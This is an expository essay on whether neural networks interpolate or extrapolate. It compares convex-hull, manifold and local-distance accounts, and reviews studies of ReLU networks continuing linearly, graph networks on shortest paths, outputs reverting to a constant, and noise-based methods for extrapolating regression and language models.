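The pixels of a photograph are far from independent, and many researchers think that natural images lie on or near a latent manifold, a surface of few dimensions within the space of all possible pixel values. Balestriero and colleagues used artificial data to test whether such structure reduces the number of examples needed. With ordinary Gaussian points, they needed roughly 10 points in two dimensions and about 250 in seven to give a new point an even chance of falling in the hull. They then drew points from a curve that winds through several dimensions. One number is enough to locate a point on such a curve, but the number of examples needed still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the curve winds through. This growth depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space, such as a line or a plane, that contains all the data. When they placed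 four-dimensional flat data in a larger space, the extra dimensions did not change the number of examples needed.

A circle of radius 1 shows why a curved surface doesn't help, even though a single angle specifies each point on it. If the training points are at 0 and 90 degrees, a new point at 45 degrees lies between them along the circle, at about (0.71, 0.71). But every weighted average of the two training points lies on the straight line between them, which passes inside the circle through (0.5, 0.5) and misses the new point. However many points on the circle are in the training set, every other point on the circle is outside their convex hull.

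Balestriero and colleagues tested real images from three standard collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). They either kept only a central patch of each image or blurred and shrank the whole image, and they increased the size step by step to 147 pixel values, which is less than 1 per cent of an original ImageNet image. As the size increased, the share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell exponentially, becoming negligible well below full size.

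But a network's last layer classifies an image from an embedding, or learned representation, which is a list of numbers that earlier layers compute from the pixels. Test images may fall inside the hull of the training images' embeddings. Balestriero and colleagues took embeddings of 512 numbers from an image network called ResNet-18, once with random weights and once after training on ImageNet. For comparison, they used random weighted sums of the pixels. From each embedding they picked 10, 20 or 30 of the 512 numbers at random and counted the test images in the hull.

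| Images | Embedding | In hull, 10 numbers | In hull, 20 numbers | In hull, 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | random sums | 83% | 12% | 0% |
| MNIST | untrained network | 94% | 21% | 0% |
| MNIST | trained network | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | random sums | 89% | 41% | 15% |
| CIFAR | untrained network | 88% | 23% | 0% |
| CIFAR | trained network | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | random sums | 81% | 48% | 22% |
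| ImageNet | untrained network | 91% | 30% | 3% |
| ImageNet | trained network | 90% | 26% | 1% |

The shares cannot be higher for all 512 numbers, because any set of weights that reproduces a test image in all 512 also reproduces it in any 30 of them. For the photographs, training the network made little difference.

These shares also show that the first threshold, 2^(d/2)/d, is wrong. For 30 dimensions it is about 1,100. The training sets had 50,000 images or more, so nearly every test image should have been inside the hull, but most were outside. The Gaussian threshold is about 150 for 10 dimensions, 22,000 for 20 and 3.3 million for 30, which roughly matches the fall in the table. Balestriero and colleagues remark that embedded images behave more like Gaussian points than raw pixels do.

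*Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) also reports that all the test images for standard classification models lie well outside the hull, whether the coordinates are pixels, wavelets (a way of recording detail at several scales) or the internal representations of trained networks. In physics, Zeni, Anelli and colleagues (2021) studied models that predict the forces and energies of groups of atoms from a description of how the atoms are arranged. They found that these models also make nearly all their predictions outside the hull, contrary to what people in that field had assumed.

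Balestriero and colleagues conclude that current models extrapolate all the time, and that the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation, when defined by the convex hull, does not indicate how well a model will generalise. The second conclusion is more useful. Their test images lie outside the hull but come from the same sources as the training images, and image networks classify such images well, so being outside the hull cannot be what makes a network fail on other inputs. But this result is not evidence that networks succeed on inputs outside the support of the training distribution, because none of the test images were of that kind. Balestriero and colleagues end by calling for a geometric definition that does indicate how well a model will generalise.

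### The hull and Marcus's training space

If the training vectors are [101] and [011], then [111] is inside the training space as Marcus defines it but outside the convex hull of the two vectors. Any weighted average of them has the form [λ, 1 − λ, 1], and its first two numbers cannot both be 1.

The same holds for every binary vector that is not in the training set. Suppose a weighted average of training vectors equals some binary vector v. Where v has a 1, every training vector with a positive weight must also have a 1, since a single 0 would bring the average below 1. Where v has a 0, they must all have a 0 for the same reason. Every training vector with a positive weight is therefore identical to v, so v must be in the training set. This means that when features take only two values, no new input counts as interpolation under the convex hull definition.

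More data doesn't change this. Bonnet and colleagues recall an earlier result about random corners of a cube in d dimensions, or equivalently, random binary vectors of length d. Once more than about 1.21^d corners have been drawn, their convex hull fills nearly the whole volume of the cube. For vectors of length 100, that is roughly 240 million corners. Even then, every corner that has not been drawn is outside the hull.

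In the even-number task, any even numbers missing from the training set are outside the hull, and so are all the odd numbers. The hull therefore cannot separate the inputs a network copies correctly from the ones it gets wrong. By Marcus's definition, the missing even numbers can be inside the training space while every odd number is outside it, and his proof explains why the odd numbers are harder. For binary vectors, the training space consists of the corners of the box formed by the separate ranges. SAS distinguishes this box from the hull.

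Like the training space, the hull depends on how the inputs are encoded. In the balance beam task, 3 weights is inside the hull of 2 and 4 if the number of weights is encoded as a single quantity, but not if each number has its own input unit.

Two-dimensional plots of data can make points outside a convex hull appear to be inside it. Balestriero and colleagues used eight popular methods to plot the 256 corners of an eight-dimensional cube in two dimensions. Each corner is outside the hull of the others, but many appeared to lie among them in the plots. Such plots may lead people to believe that a network mostly interpolates when, by the hull definition, it never does.

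### Interpolation on a latent manifold

One reply is that the hull is the right sort of boundary but Balestriero and colleagues looked for it in the wrong space. François Chollet gives the best-known account of this view in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, each with 256 possible brightness levels, so there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images, a number with almost 1,900 digits. Hardly any of them look like a handwritten digit. A small change to an image of a digit usually leaves it readable, and a series of small changes can turn one digit into another, with every image along the way still looking like a digit or nearly so. Chollet therefore describes the digits as a manifold. The manifold hypothesis is that all natural data, including faces, voices and language, have this structure.

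If the manifold hypothesis is right, taking a weighted average of two images is the wrong way to find an image between them. Averaging the pixels of a 3 and a 7 gives two faint digits on top of each other, whereas a path along the manifold passes through shapes that someone might have written. Chollet compares the data to a sheet of paper crumpled into a ball, which training a network gradually uncrumples. A point can then lie between two others on the uncrumpled sheet even if it was far from the straight line between them in the ball.

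An experiment in his book, meant to show how irrelevant inputs mislead a network, also shows that hull membership can have little to do with the task. He attached 784 random numbers to every MNIST image in one version and 784 zeros in another. Adding zeros doesn't change whether a test image is inside the hull of the training images. Adding random numbers would almost certainly put it outside, even if its pixels had been inside, because no average of the training images would match all the added numbers. Yet the network trained with random numbers was only about one percentage point less accurate than the one trained with zeros.

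Chollet also argues that interpolation on the manifold gives only what he calls local generalisation, which covers inputs close to known ones. A network therefore needs training data that cover the manifold densely, and he advises readers never to expect more from a deep learning model than "crude interpolation between its training samples". The chapter summary in *Fundamentals of machine learning*, on the site of its publisher, Manning, likewise describes such models as limited to inputs "very close to what they've seen during training". Chollet thinks people deal with greater novelty through abstraction, reasoning and other abilities that are not interpolation. His account is meant to explain both why networks succeed and why they fail, but explaining failure this way requires measuring closeness on a manifold that nobody can observe directly.

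### Looking for the manifold in the last hidden layer

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, tried to find such a manifold inside trained networks. He started with an example of two nerve cells, each of which responds most strongly at one position along a line and less strongly further away. Suppose the first cell's activity at position x is e^(−x²) and the second's is e^(−(x−1)²). The training positions are 0 and 1, and the new position is 0.5.

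| Position | First cell | Second cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (training) | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 1 (training) | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 (new) | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Average of the two training points | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The new point, 0.5, is halfway between the training positions on the line, but in the space of cell activities it misses the straight segment joining the training points, for the same reason as the new point on the circle. Bonnasse-Gahot argues that the units of a network may likewise spread a simple quantity over many numbers. Testing whether a new input falls inside the convex hull in the space of those numbers would then give the wrong answer.

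He trained fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, which has photographs of ten kinds of object. Each network had 128 units in its last hidden layer, just before the output. After training, he froze each network and fitted an autoencoder to the activities of those 128 units. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer, which here had 2, 4, 8 or 16 units. He then replaced the 128 activities with the autoencoder's reconstruction and used the frozen output layer to classify the test images. If accuracy stayed the same, the few values in the middle layer contained the information needed for classification.

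Bonnasse-Gahot first checked the method on artificial data with a known number of underlying dimensions. Accuracy returned to its original level when the middle layer had that many dimensions. For the image networks, 8 dimensions were enough, and sometimes 4. With 2, 4 or 8 dimensions, almost all the test images were in the convex hull of the training images. More accurate networks needed fewer dimensions. Bonnasse-Gahot concludes that these networks interpolate by Balestriero and colleagues' own definition.

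The count of images inside the hull is weaker evidence than it looks. With 8 dimensions, the Gaussian threshold is about 55 points, and these training sets contain tens of thousands. Nearly any new image from the same source would land inside, whether or not the network uses anything like interpolation. The number of dimensions explains this result, just as it explains why images fall outside the hull with 512 numbers. When Bonnasse-Gahot allowed 16 dimensions, only about half the test images were inside, although the 16 numbers preserve the classification at least as well. Whether new images fall inside the hull thus depends on how narrow a middle layer the researcher chooses. Bonnasse-Gahot chooses the smallest one that works, on the grounds that it estimates the true dimension of the data.

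That estimate may reflect the task as much as the images. The output layer computes a score for each of the ten classes and picks the highest. This choice depends only on the differences between the scores, which nine numbers can specify. Nine numbers are therefore always enough to preserve the decisions of a ten-class network of this design, however complicated its inputs are. Finding that 8 or fewer suffice is informative about the last hidden layer, but it is not strong evidence that natural images themselves have so few dimensions. However, Bonnasse-Gahot notes that other researchers reached similar estimates for the same two collections using different methods.

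His other result doesn't depend on this count. The 16-dimensional space had plenty of test images both inside and outside the hull, so he could test whether accuracy depended more on being inside it or on being close to a training image. The closer a test image was to its nearest training image, the more likely the network was to classify it correctly, both inside and outside the hull. In a statistical model containing both factors, distance contributed most, while the effect of being inside the hull was inconsistent across networks. Distance was also related to accuracy in the space of the original 128 activities, and the relation was stronger in the better networks. The exception was the fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, which performed poorly and did not follow the pattern for some distance measures.

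Bonnasse-Gahot takes this as support for Chollet's local generalisation, in which a network's accuracy declines as inputs get further from the training data, regardless of the convex hull. But his test images all came from the same collections as the training images. The distant ones were odd cases, such as a badly written 4, which can be difficult for reasons other than distance. The experiment suggests that distance predicts errors better than the hull does within one distribution. It does not show how quickly accuracy falls for kinds of input that the collections lack.

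### Whether both accounts can be right

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, the philosopher Freeborn (2026) proposes that both sides are probably right, because most predictions of deep networks are extrapolations relative to the hull but close to interpolations on the manifold. He adds that networks probably extrapolate poorly beyond the manifold, because the regularities they learn often stop holding not far outside the training data.

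The first part of this is correct. The circle and the two nerve cells both show that a point can be outside the hull in one set of coordinates and between its neighbours in another. Once each side specifies its space, the two no longer disagree about whether a given test image is inside the data. They still disagree about which space, if either, helps to predict errors, and Bonnasse-Gahot's comparison is relevant to that question.

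The second part is an empirical claim, and Marcus's task shows that testing it requires identifying the manifold. Even binary numbers all end in 0, so those with ten digits lie in a flat nine-dimensional space, and every odd number lies off it. If that flat space is the manifold, Freeborn's account predicts the result he reports from Marcus's experiment, in which the network generalised to new even numbers but failed on odd ones. Here the manifold view agrees with Marcus's training space, while the convex hull does not separate the new even numbers from the odd ones. But the manifold is obvious only because Marcus chose which numbers to leave out. If the whole training set is [101] and [011], the data fit both a straight line that misses [111] and a plane that contains it, and the two points do not determine which is the manifold.

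Freeborn regards the dispute about extrapolation as a substitute for a harder one about whether networks understand anything. He compares Tycho Brahe, who could estimate the positions of Mars by interpolating between his accurate records, with Johannes Kepler, who derived them from an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. For Freeborn, Kepler understood more because his predictions followed from a model of the orbit. But because the orbit repeats, Mars can be close to a position Brahe recorded even on a date outside the range of his observations. Whether Kepler's prediction was an extrapolation therefore depends on whether the coordinate is time or position along the ellipse, though he deserves the same credit either way.

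### Redescribing success as interpolation

If people may choose the space after seeing the results, they can describe any success as interpolation. Suppose a network learns to tell odd numbers from even ones using only the numbers from 0 to 999, and then correctly classifies 1,000,007. On the number line, this is extrapolation far beyond the training range. Someone then finds that one of the network's layers represents only the last digit. In that space, 1,000,007 is the same point as the hundred training numbers that end in 7, so the prediction counts as interpolation. Had the network got the answer wrong, the same person could have said that the number was off the manifold, so this kind of explanation can't predict whether the network will succeed.

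This is the problem with Dietterich's view that a method which seems to extrapolate has found a representation in which it interpolates. Describing it this way can still show what the network learned, in this case to look at the last digit. But it doesn't establish a limit on what networks can do, because if finding the right representation counts as interpolation, a network that only interpolates could still discover a general rule.

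The objection applies to only part of Bonnasse-Gahot's work. He fitted the autoencoder on training images alone, and his basic distance measure does not use the correct answers for the test images. His claim could therefore have been refuted if distance had turned out to be unrelated to accuracy. For some of the weaker networks, distance did not behave as expected. But the claim is not fully independent of the networks' success, because he measured distance in spaces that each network had learned for classification. An image may end up between the clusters for two classes, far from most training images, because the network has trouble classifying it.

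His hull test can also count an input as inside the hull when it has nothing to do with the training data, because an autoencoder gives coordinates to any input. If each point in the circle example is described only by its angle, a point at 45 degrees but twice as far from the centre has an angle between those of the training points, even though it isn't on the circle. A network trained on digits can likewise turn a photograph of a truck into eight numbers, and those numbers may fall inside the hull. A fair test must also measure how far an input is from the manifold, for example by how badly the autoencoder reconstructs it.

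A researcher could make the manifold claim testable by choosing the coordinates before training any network, based on how the data were made. For example, she could rotate images of digits by angles between −30 and 30 degrees, leave out those between 10 and 15, and train on the rest. The manifold view predicts that accuracy will be high in this small gap and will fall as the angle increases beyond 30 degrees. Widening the gap should lower accuracy in the middle of it, and putting images back should raise accuracy again. This would also show whether distance causes the errors, since she would be changing the training data and not just sorting test images by how hard they turned out to be. If the network did as well at 60 degrees as at 12, the claim would be wrong for this task, and nobody could defend it by finding a new space in which 60 degrees is close to 12. She would have to avoid digits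 such as 6 and 9, which look like each other when rotated by large angles.

Text has no coordinate as convenient as an angle. To test the claim that language models only interpolate, researchers need access to the training text and a measure of how far a question is from it. They need to fix that measure before they know which questions the model answers correctly.

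## What a trained network computes far from its data

When a task has an ordered input, such as a length or a mass, researchers can test a trained network beyond the training range and compare its output with the correct output. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) did this for ReLU networks in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, asking which function such a network computes outside the support of its training distribution.

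Inputs along a ray from the origin can be written tv, where v is a fixed direction and t is the distance travelled. A unit in the first layer outputs max(0, t(w·v) + b), where w·v is the weighted sum of the numbers in v and b is a constant. As t grows, this output switches between zero and a straight line at most once, so the output of a network with one hidden layer is exactly straight after its last unit has switched. But the last switch could happen far from the data, and in the two-unit example at the start of the report, the slope could be anything. Both the location of the last switch and the slope after it depend on the weights and constants that gradient descent finds.

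### Straight lines beyond the training range

Xu and colleagues' first theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained to minimise squared error under three idealised conditions. The layer is infinitely wide, its random starting weights have a particular scale, and each training step is infinitely small. Under these conditions, which theorists call the neural tangent kernel regime, training gives the same result as a simpler method whose solution can be written as a formula. The theorem states that for any direction v and any h > 0, as t grows,

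f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → β_v h.

Here β_v is a fixed slope that depends on the training data and the direction. The network's slope comes within ε of β_v at a distance proportional to 1/ε, so going ten times further out reduces the upper bound on the gap to a tenth.

A unit is active when w·v + b/t is positive. Far from the origin, b/t is tiny, so only units whose w·v is almost zero can still switch on or off. Their share shrinks in proportion to 1/t, which explains the rate.

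Xu and colleagues also trained ordinary networks, with two or four layers and 64 to 512 units per layer, on quadratic functions, cosines, square roots and sums of absolute values. For more than 2,000 combinations of data and settings, they picked 5,000 random directions and recorded 100 outputs along each, starting at the edge of the training region. They fitted a straight line to those outputs and calculated R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for. They write in the main text that R² was always above 0.99, but in the appendix that it was above 0.99 in more than 96 per cent of cases. For comparison, a straight line fitted to x² between 1 and 11 has an R² of about 0.96. The networks' outputs were therefore clearly straighter than a parabola, and most became straight almost immediately outside the training range.

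Suppose a network learns y = x² perfectly on the range from −2 to 2. At x = 2 the curve has height 4 and slope 4. A network that continues with that slope computes 4x − 4 for larger x.

| x | True value x² | Straight continuation 4x − 4 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| 10 | 100 | 36 | 64 |
| 20 | 400 | 76 | 324 |

The error is (x − 2)², so it is small just outside the range and grows without limit. This is an idealised case, because the theorem does not establish that the final slope equals the slope at the edge. But a parabola eventually outgrows a straight line of any slope. If a network learns cos(2πx) between −1 and 1, the slope at the edge is zero, so the continuation stays at 1. This matches the true value at x = 2 and x = 3, but at x = 1.5 the true value is −1.

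Failures of this kind were known long before ReLU units became common. Xu and colleagues cite two 1992 papers, one by Etienne Barnard and L. Wessels and one by Pamela Haley and Donald Soloway, in which feedforward networks failed to extrapolate simple polynomials. The S-shaped units common at that time have bounded outputs, so a sum of a fixed number of them with fixed weights is also bounded. A network that outputs such a sum must therefore fail on any polynomial that keeps growing, however well it fits the training range.

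### When the straight line is the right answer

If the target is itself linear, a straight continuation can be correct everywhere. Xu and colleagues' second theorem gives a condition under which this happens. The theorem assumes that the target is a weighted sum of the inputs, and that the support of the training distribution contains a connected region that every ray from the origin passes through, such as a cube around the origin. In the same idealised regime, the network's function then approaches the target everywhere as the number of examples grows. For d inputs, 2d examples are enough if they lie along d perpendicular directions and their opposites.

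This condition is stricter than the one for a linear model. With one input and the target y = 3x, a model limited to straight lines through zero can find the slope from the single point x = 1. A ReLU network needs examples on both sides of zero, because different units are active on each side. With data from the positive side alone, the slope on the negative side would be undetermined, or would at least depend on the network's inductive biases.

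The experiments agreed with the theorem. Networks trained on data covering all directions extrapolated linear functions well across many settings. When Xu and colleagues allowed only positive values for some inputs, or fixed one input at 0.1 during training, the errors became much larger. Fixing an input recreates Marcus's even-number task with ordinary quantities, because the training data contain no information about how the output should change with that input. Xu and colleagues also connect the condition to misleading correlations. If every camel in a collection of photographs stands in a desert, the data contain no examples in the direction "camel without desert".

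Sums of absolute values, such as |x₁| + |x₂|, have corners but are straight along any ray from the origin, so the first theorem does not rule out extrapolating them correctly. Some of the trained networks did so, while others with different settings did not. Being able to represent the right continuation was therefore not enough for a network to learn it.

### Units that resemble the target

Networks with other activation functions extrapolate differently. Xu and colleagues tried the S-shaped function tanh, the cosine and the square. Each worked when it resembled the target, but even then had its own difficulties. Tanh networks extrapolated a tanh target only if the training range was wide enough, and they did not extrapolate the other targets. Cosine networks were so hard to train that the experiments used only one or two inputs.

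A two-layer network of squaring units, trained on a quadratic target with inputs between −1 and 1, extrapolated it to inputs between −5 and 5. A four-layer network extrapolated worse because the extra layers made it more expressive. Its signal passes through three rounds of squaring, so its output can contain powers up to x⁸. Such a network can compute x², but it can also fit the training range with a mixture of higher powers that is badly wrong outside it.

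Andrew Trask and colleagues built units for arithmetic in 2018. Their unit for multiplication takes the logarithm of each input, forms a weighted sum, and reverses the logarithm at the end. Since

a × b = exp(log a + log b),

multiplication becomes addition in the middle of the calculation. If training on small numbers gives both weights the value 1, the same weights turn 300 and 500 into 150,000. But a slight inaccuracy matters more for larger numbers. If both weights are 1.01, the answer for 3 × 5 is about 3 per cent too high, while the answer for 300 × 500 is almost 13 per cent too high. Logarithms also need positive inputs, so the design requires some further arrangement for zero and negative numbers.

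In 2020, Liu Ziyin and colleagues proposed a unit for periodic functions that computes x + sin²(x). The x term keeps the output rising, which makes the unit easier to train than a pure cosine, and the sin²(x) term adds a repeating wave. Adding the unit's outputs for x and −x cancels the rising part and leaves only the wave, 2 sin²(x). A network of these units can therefore continue a cycle outside the training range, where a ReLU network would produce a straight line. The network still has to learn the period from the data, and a small error in the period eventually puts the predicted wave out of phase with the true one.

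### Why graph networks can find shortest paths

A graph neural network works on a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges, like towns joined by roads. It keeps a list of numbers for each node. In every round, a small ordinary network processes the numbers of each neighbouring node together with those of the connecting edge, and the graph network combines the results, usually by adding them. By 2020, researchers had found that some graph networks worked on graphs much larger than any in training. This was puzzling because the small networks inside them extrapolated poorly on simple curves.

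Xu and colleagues explain this by comparing the network with a standard algorithm for shortest paths, the Bellman–Ford algorithm. In each round, the algorithm updates the shortest known distance from the starting node to each node u:

new distance to u = minimum over neighbours v of (old distance to v + length of edge from v to u).

Suppose a road of length 2 leads from town A to town B, and one of length 5 leads from A to C. Roads of length 6 and 1 lead from B and C, respectively, to D. After the first round, the distance is 2 for B and 5 for C. In the second round, the distance for D is the smaller of 2 + 6 and 5 + 1, which is 6.

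The only nonlinear step is taking the minimum. If the graph network is designed to take the minimum of the neighbours' results, the small network inside it has to learn only addition, which is linear, so a ReLU network can continue it correctly beyond the training range. If the graph network adds up the neighbours' results instead, the small networks must approximate the minimum themselves. They may do so within the training range, but the approximation fails outside it because their outputs become nearly linear.

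To test this, Xu and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 graphs with 20 to 40 nodes and edge lengths between 1 and 5. The 2,500 test graphs had 50 to 70 nodes, and in the harder version their edge lengths went up to 10. Networks with the built-in minimum extrapolated well, while those that added up the results from each node's neighbours did not. The choice made much less difference within the training distribution. Errors also depended on the training graphs, and were high when these had very few or very many edges and lowest in between.

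The test graphs were larger but did not require longer calculations. The networks used three rounds of updates, and Xu and colleagues chose start and end nodes whose shortest path could be computed in that many rounds. The networks' success therefore showed that the addition they had learned carried over to longer distances and larger graphs, but not that a network can carry out more steps than it did in training.

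A simpler task was to find the largest number of neighbours that any node has. Xu and colleagues trained networks on graphs with 20 to 30 nodes and tested them on graphs with 50 to 100. Networks that took a maximum over the nodes still worked on the larger graphs, but those that took a sum did not. They also proved, for a simplified version of this task, that a network with a built-in maximum learns the right function if the training graphs vary enough. A training set of only closed loops doesn't vary enough, because every node in a loop has two neighbours and the answer is always 2.

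The matching operation can also go into the input. In a third task, a graph network predicted the next velocities of three bodies moving under gravity. During training the bodies were at least 30 metres apart, and in one test they were 1 to 20 metres apart. Gravity weakens with the square of the distance, so at 10 metres the pull is nine times as strong as at 30, and at 1 metre it is 900 times as strong. Given only masses, positions and velocities, the network extrapolated poorly both to shorter distances and to doubled masses. Xu and colleagues then added to each edge the quantity

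mass of the other body × displacement towards it / distance³.

This input adds no new information, since it can be calculated from the masses and positions, but it leaves the network with an almost linear task, and extrapolation improved. It is also Newton's law of gravity without the constant, so here the researchers supplied the relationship that Halley used to predict his comet, rather than leaving the network to discover it.

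### Networks that revert to a constant

A picture has no single quantity that can be extended past a largest value, and image networks often behave in ways the x² example would not suggest. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less like the training data, the outputs of networks with many inputs often approach a constant. This constant is usually close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the single answer that would give the lowest average training error if the network had to ignore its input. With squared error, this is the average of the training targets. For a classifier trained on ten equally common kinds of object, it is a probability of 10 per cent for each.

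Their experiments covered eight datasets, three measures of error, and both convolutional networks and transformers, the type of network used in language models. The unfamiliar inputs included noisy photographs, sketches of objects that the network had seen only in photographs, and product reviews from a shifted distribution. To measure how unfamiliar each collection of inputs was, Kang and colleagues trained a separate, simple model to tell it apart from the training data. A score of 0.5 means the model could not distinguish the two, and 1 means it always could. The score does not depend on the tested network's predictions, so it avoids the circularity of judging distance in a space that the network has learned. As the score rose, the predictions moved closer to the optimal constant.

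Kang and colleagues traced this to the later layers of networks trained on digits and small photographs. The weights there respond strongly only to the few patterns that training images produce in their inputs. Unfamiliar images produce patterns that overlap less with these, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. The output then comes mostly from the constants that each unit adds. When the researchers set the signal at one of the last layers to zero, the output was close to the optimal constant.

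Some of the networks predicted a number together with its uncertainty, and the predicted uncertainty grew as the inputs became stranger. A general shrinking of outputs would also make a classifier less certain, but it would not explain this growth. Kang and colleagues note that the pattern has exceptions, such as adversarial inputs (inputs altered on purpose to mislead a network), and they do not claim to know exactly when reversion occurs.

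Reverting to a constant is predictable, but it isn't successful extrapolation, because the constant contains no information about the new input. It can still be useful if the constant stands for a safe action. Kang and colleagues let a network name one of ten classes or decline to answer, with a reward of 1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. Averaged over the training set, naming any one class earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. On unfamiliar images, the predictions of a network trained to predict rewards should therefore revert towards −3.5 for every class and 0 for declining. The network did decline more often as images became less familiar. An ordinary classifier almost never declined, because declining was never the right answer in its training data, and it earned much less on unfamiliar images.

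These findings are compatible with Xu and colleagues' straight lines. Kang and colleagues' theorem concerns deep ReLU networks without added constants. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number t multiplies its output by t, so the network is exactly linear along every ray from the origin. The slope shrinks in unfamiliar directions. A noisy photograph points in a new direction, but its pixels stay within the usual limits, so it is no larger than an ordinary photograph and a small slope gives a small signal.

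If someone could keep enlarging the input in a fixed direction, a ReLU network's scores would eventually follow straight lines. Suppose the scores for two classes are 2t and t, where t measures how far the input has been enlarged. At t = 1 the usual conversion into probabilities gives the leading class 73 per cent, but at t = 10 it gives more than 99.99 per cent, whether or not the class is correct. Matthias Hein and two colleagues described this growing confidence of ReLU networks in 2019. Whether a network becomes cautious or overconfident therefore depends on both how and how far the input moves from the training data.

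### How far models that fit the same data can disagree

Another question is how much the data leave open. *Engression* defines the extrapolation uncertainty of a class of functions as the largest possible disagreement, within a given distance of the support, between two members that agree everywhere on it. In symbols,

U(δ) = the largest value of |f(x′) − f′(x′)|,

where x′ can be any point within a distance δ of the support, and f and f′ any two functions in the class that are identical on the support. The bound of 2Lδ for functions with slopes no steeper than L, given earlier, is one such value. For straight lines the uncertainty is zero at every distance, because a line is fixed by its values on any interval.

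Zero uncertainty means only that the assumptions and the data together leave a single answer, which may be wrong. For example, someone who considers only straight lines can have no extrapolation uncertainty even when the true function is a curve.

A trained network's predictions far from its data also depend on more than the class of functions it can represent. In *Engression*'s air pollution example, networks learned to predict one pollutant from another using only the lowest quarter of the values. With ordinary regression, ten random starts for each of several designs gave similar predictions inside the training range and widely scattered ones outside it. Adding layers increased the scatter. Each network may continue in a nearly straight line, consistent with Xu and colleagues' result, but with ordinary regression the slope can differ from one random start to the next.

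The method proposed in *Engression* reduces the scatter by using the noise in the data. Suppose y = (x + η)², where η is random and spread evenly between −1 and 1, and all training inputs lie between 1 and 2. At x = 2, x + η varies between 1 and 3, so the outcomes run from 1 to 9. The largest outcome gives the square function's value at 3, although no training input was above 2.

Reading the outcomes this way requires knowing how much the noise can shift the input, which can also be worked out from the data. At x = 1 the largest outcome is 4, which is also the middle outcome at x = 2. If the curve always rises, the noise must therefore be able to add 1 to the input. A model that predicts only the average outcome loses this information, so the method fits the whole distribution of outcomes.

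All this relies on the noise being added before the function is applied. If instead y = x² + η, the outcomes at x = 2 run from 3 to 5 and give no information about x = 3. *Engression* proves that for increasing functions the uncertainty is zero when noise of unlimited size is added before the function, and infinite when it is added afterwards. With noise of limited size, the curve can be learned from the data only a limited distance past the edge of the training range. In the air-pollution example, the method was accurate for some distance beyond that range and then became less accurate. Where the noise enters is again an assumption about how the data were produced.

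### Perturbing the text given to a language model

Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to text in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*. Their functions are language models, which output probabilities for the next token. The disagreement between two models is measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of next tokens. It ranges from 0, when the predictions are identical, to 1, when no token has a positive probability under both models. The distance between two passages can be the number of positions at which their tokens differ.

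The method alters the passage slightly before the model reads it. In most of the experiments, a program picked some of the words at random and inserted synonyms for them at random positions, both during training and whenever the model generated text. The altered passage corresponds to x + η in the regression example. If altering an unfamiliar passage produces the same altered passages, with the same probabilities, as altering a familiar one, the model must treat both alike, and Cen and colleagues prove that the extrapolation uncertainty is then zero.

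The proof is correct, but its condition assumes much of what we would want to show. A program that replaced every passage with random words would fully meet the condition. All models that agreed on the training text would then agree everywhere, because none of them would receive any information about the passage. The uncertainty can be low and the predictions good only if passages that the program treats alike should be continued in the same way.

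A more general theorem bounds the uncertainty after perturbation by 2α times the uncertainty before it, where α measures how easily two different passages can still be told apart after the program has altered them. This guarantees an improvement only if α is below 1/2. For a program that replaces each token independently with probability β, Cen and colleagues show that α is at most (1 − β) times the number of tokens open to replacement. With 20 tokens, this bound falls below 1/2 only when β is above 0.975, which means replacing nearly all of them. The experiments on real text used a perturbation setting of only 0.025, so any benefit there must have another explanation.

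Cen and colleagues first tested the method on an artificial language in which each token depends only on the one before. They trained on 500 sequences of at most ten tokens, with vocabularies of 50 to 800 tokens. They compared the model's probabilities with the true ones for pairs whose first token was missing from the training set. Stronger perturbation lowered the error, especially with large vocabularies. However, they had drawn the probabilities after each token independently at random, so the training text contained no information about what follows a missing token. The lower error on these pairs can only come from a safer guess, much like the constant that Kang and colleagues' networks reverted to.

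For real text, they trained three small models, the largest with 1.3 billion weights, on a collection of Wikipedia articles called WikiText-2. They judged the models' continuations mainly by Mauve, a score of up to 1 for how closely generated text resembles human writing overall. The results for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, were as follows, where EMO is the strongest rival training method tested on this model:

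| Test text | Standard training | EMO | With perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 (same source) | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| WikiText-103 (more Wikipedia) | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| WebText (web pages) | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| WritingPrompts (stories from Reddit) | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

Perturbation improved on standard training in every row, and with the other two models. Perturbing the text only during training, or only during use, brought no significant gain on WebText, so the improvement does not come merely from adding varied examples to the training set. But the scores measure text quality, not how far models disagree. The method also helped on the test set from the same source, where the absolute gain was largest, so it seems to be more a general improvement than a remedy for extrapolation. On WritingPrompts, every model's continuations remained far from human writing.

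The experiment also shows how hard it is to say which text is outside the data. Cen and colleagues define the support as the set of passages in the training data. By that definition, nearly every passage in the WikiText-2 test set is also outside, yet they describe results on it as interpolation. OpenAI originally trained GPT-2 on WebText, so if the experiments started from the published weights, the web pages resembled the model's earlier training data.

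### What a matching bias costs

Suppose again that the training data are values of x² for x between −2 and 2. Four methods could fit or summarise these data but give very different answers at x = 10.

| Method | How it continues | Answer at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network of squaring units | as a parabola | 100 |
| ReLU network that keeps its edge slope | as a straight line | 36 |
| Decision trees, which reuse the nearest training value | at the edge value | about 4 |
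| Optimal constant | at the average of the training values | about 1.3 |

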